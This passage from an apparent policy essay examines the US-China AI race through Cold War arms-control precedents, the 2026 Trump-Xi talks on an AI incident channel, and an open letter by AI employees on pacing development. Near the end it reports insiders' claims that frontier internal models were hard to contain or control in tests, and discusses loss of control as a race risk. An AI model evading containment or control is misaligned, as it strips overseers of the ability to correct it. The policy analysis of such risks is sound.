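The history Aschenbrenner cites partly counts against him, since he also says the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. Hatz's review gives a similar example, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear work. According to researchers she cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could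 destroy the other. Aschenbrenner's plan to dictate a safety regime from a position of strength looks much like the Baruch Plan. If the comparison holds, a large American lead would make it harder to get China's agreement.

Some cooperation needs little trust. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think safety research could succeed in this way even if treaties fail. But a study by Ding that Hatz reviews found that sharing more complex safety technologies requires close technical work, which can expose secrets, so it needs more trust.

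### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became a larger subject each time. Ferguson doubted that their May summit in Beijing had reassured Xi much. China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that officials from both countries discussed AI in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, used those meetings to press for a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents.

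The U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using it. The White House said both countries would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the announcement from China's state news agency, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

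Bessent added on 10 November that the United States and China would keep competing but would share methods of testing AI and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump publicly opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

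This promise is weaker than it sounds. "Involved" could describe an hour's study of a target or a 20-second check like those an Israeli officer described making in Gaza, and neither country could easily tell whether a person had approved a strike by the other. The incident channel has a better chance of working because it does not need inspectors. A government that has lost control of an AI system, or seems to be using one to attack someone, has its own reasons to explain quickly what is happening.

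None of this slows anyone down. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported from the meeting that the United States and China still disagreed over AI chips and export controls. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought such restrictions could strain the détente.

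Still, the talks count against the strongest form of the fourth premise, since the two governments can reach at least modest agreements about AI while they compete. It is unknown whether they could agree on limits and verify compliance, because they have not seriously tried.

### Requests to pace development

On 26 July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI could start to improve faster than people can understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate pause. They reasoned that competition discourages any single company from slowing down, so a limit would have to apply to everyone.

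The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group sceptical of both AI doom and the race, called this position incoherent because an international effort would need China, yet Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese companies of theft. But the employees who signed are not responsible for everything their employers say, and a government can restrict exports to a rival while negotiating with it, as the United States did with the Soviet Union for decades. Still, the criticism has some force, because in the two-team model, if the leader openly tries to cripple the follower, the follower has more reason to fear the leader's victory and therefore more reason to take risks.

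In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

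The report relies on insiders, and the public cannot examine the models. If the insiders are right, the case for racing has a gap. All four premises could be true and the conclusion could still be wrong, because none of them covers whether the winner can control what it has built. A government that won with a model it could not control would not have the decisive advantage it had raced for. Rendall and colleagues count loss of control as the third danger of a race, after being overtaken and provoking a war, and think it could be the worst.

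OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. If Anthropic does so alone, OpenAI is the company best placed to overtake it.
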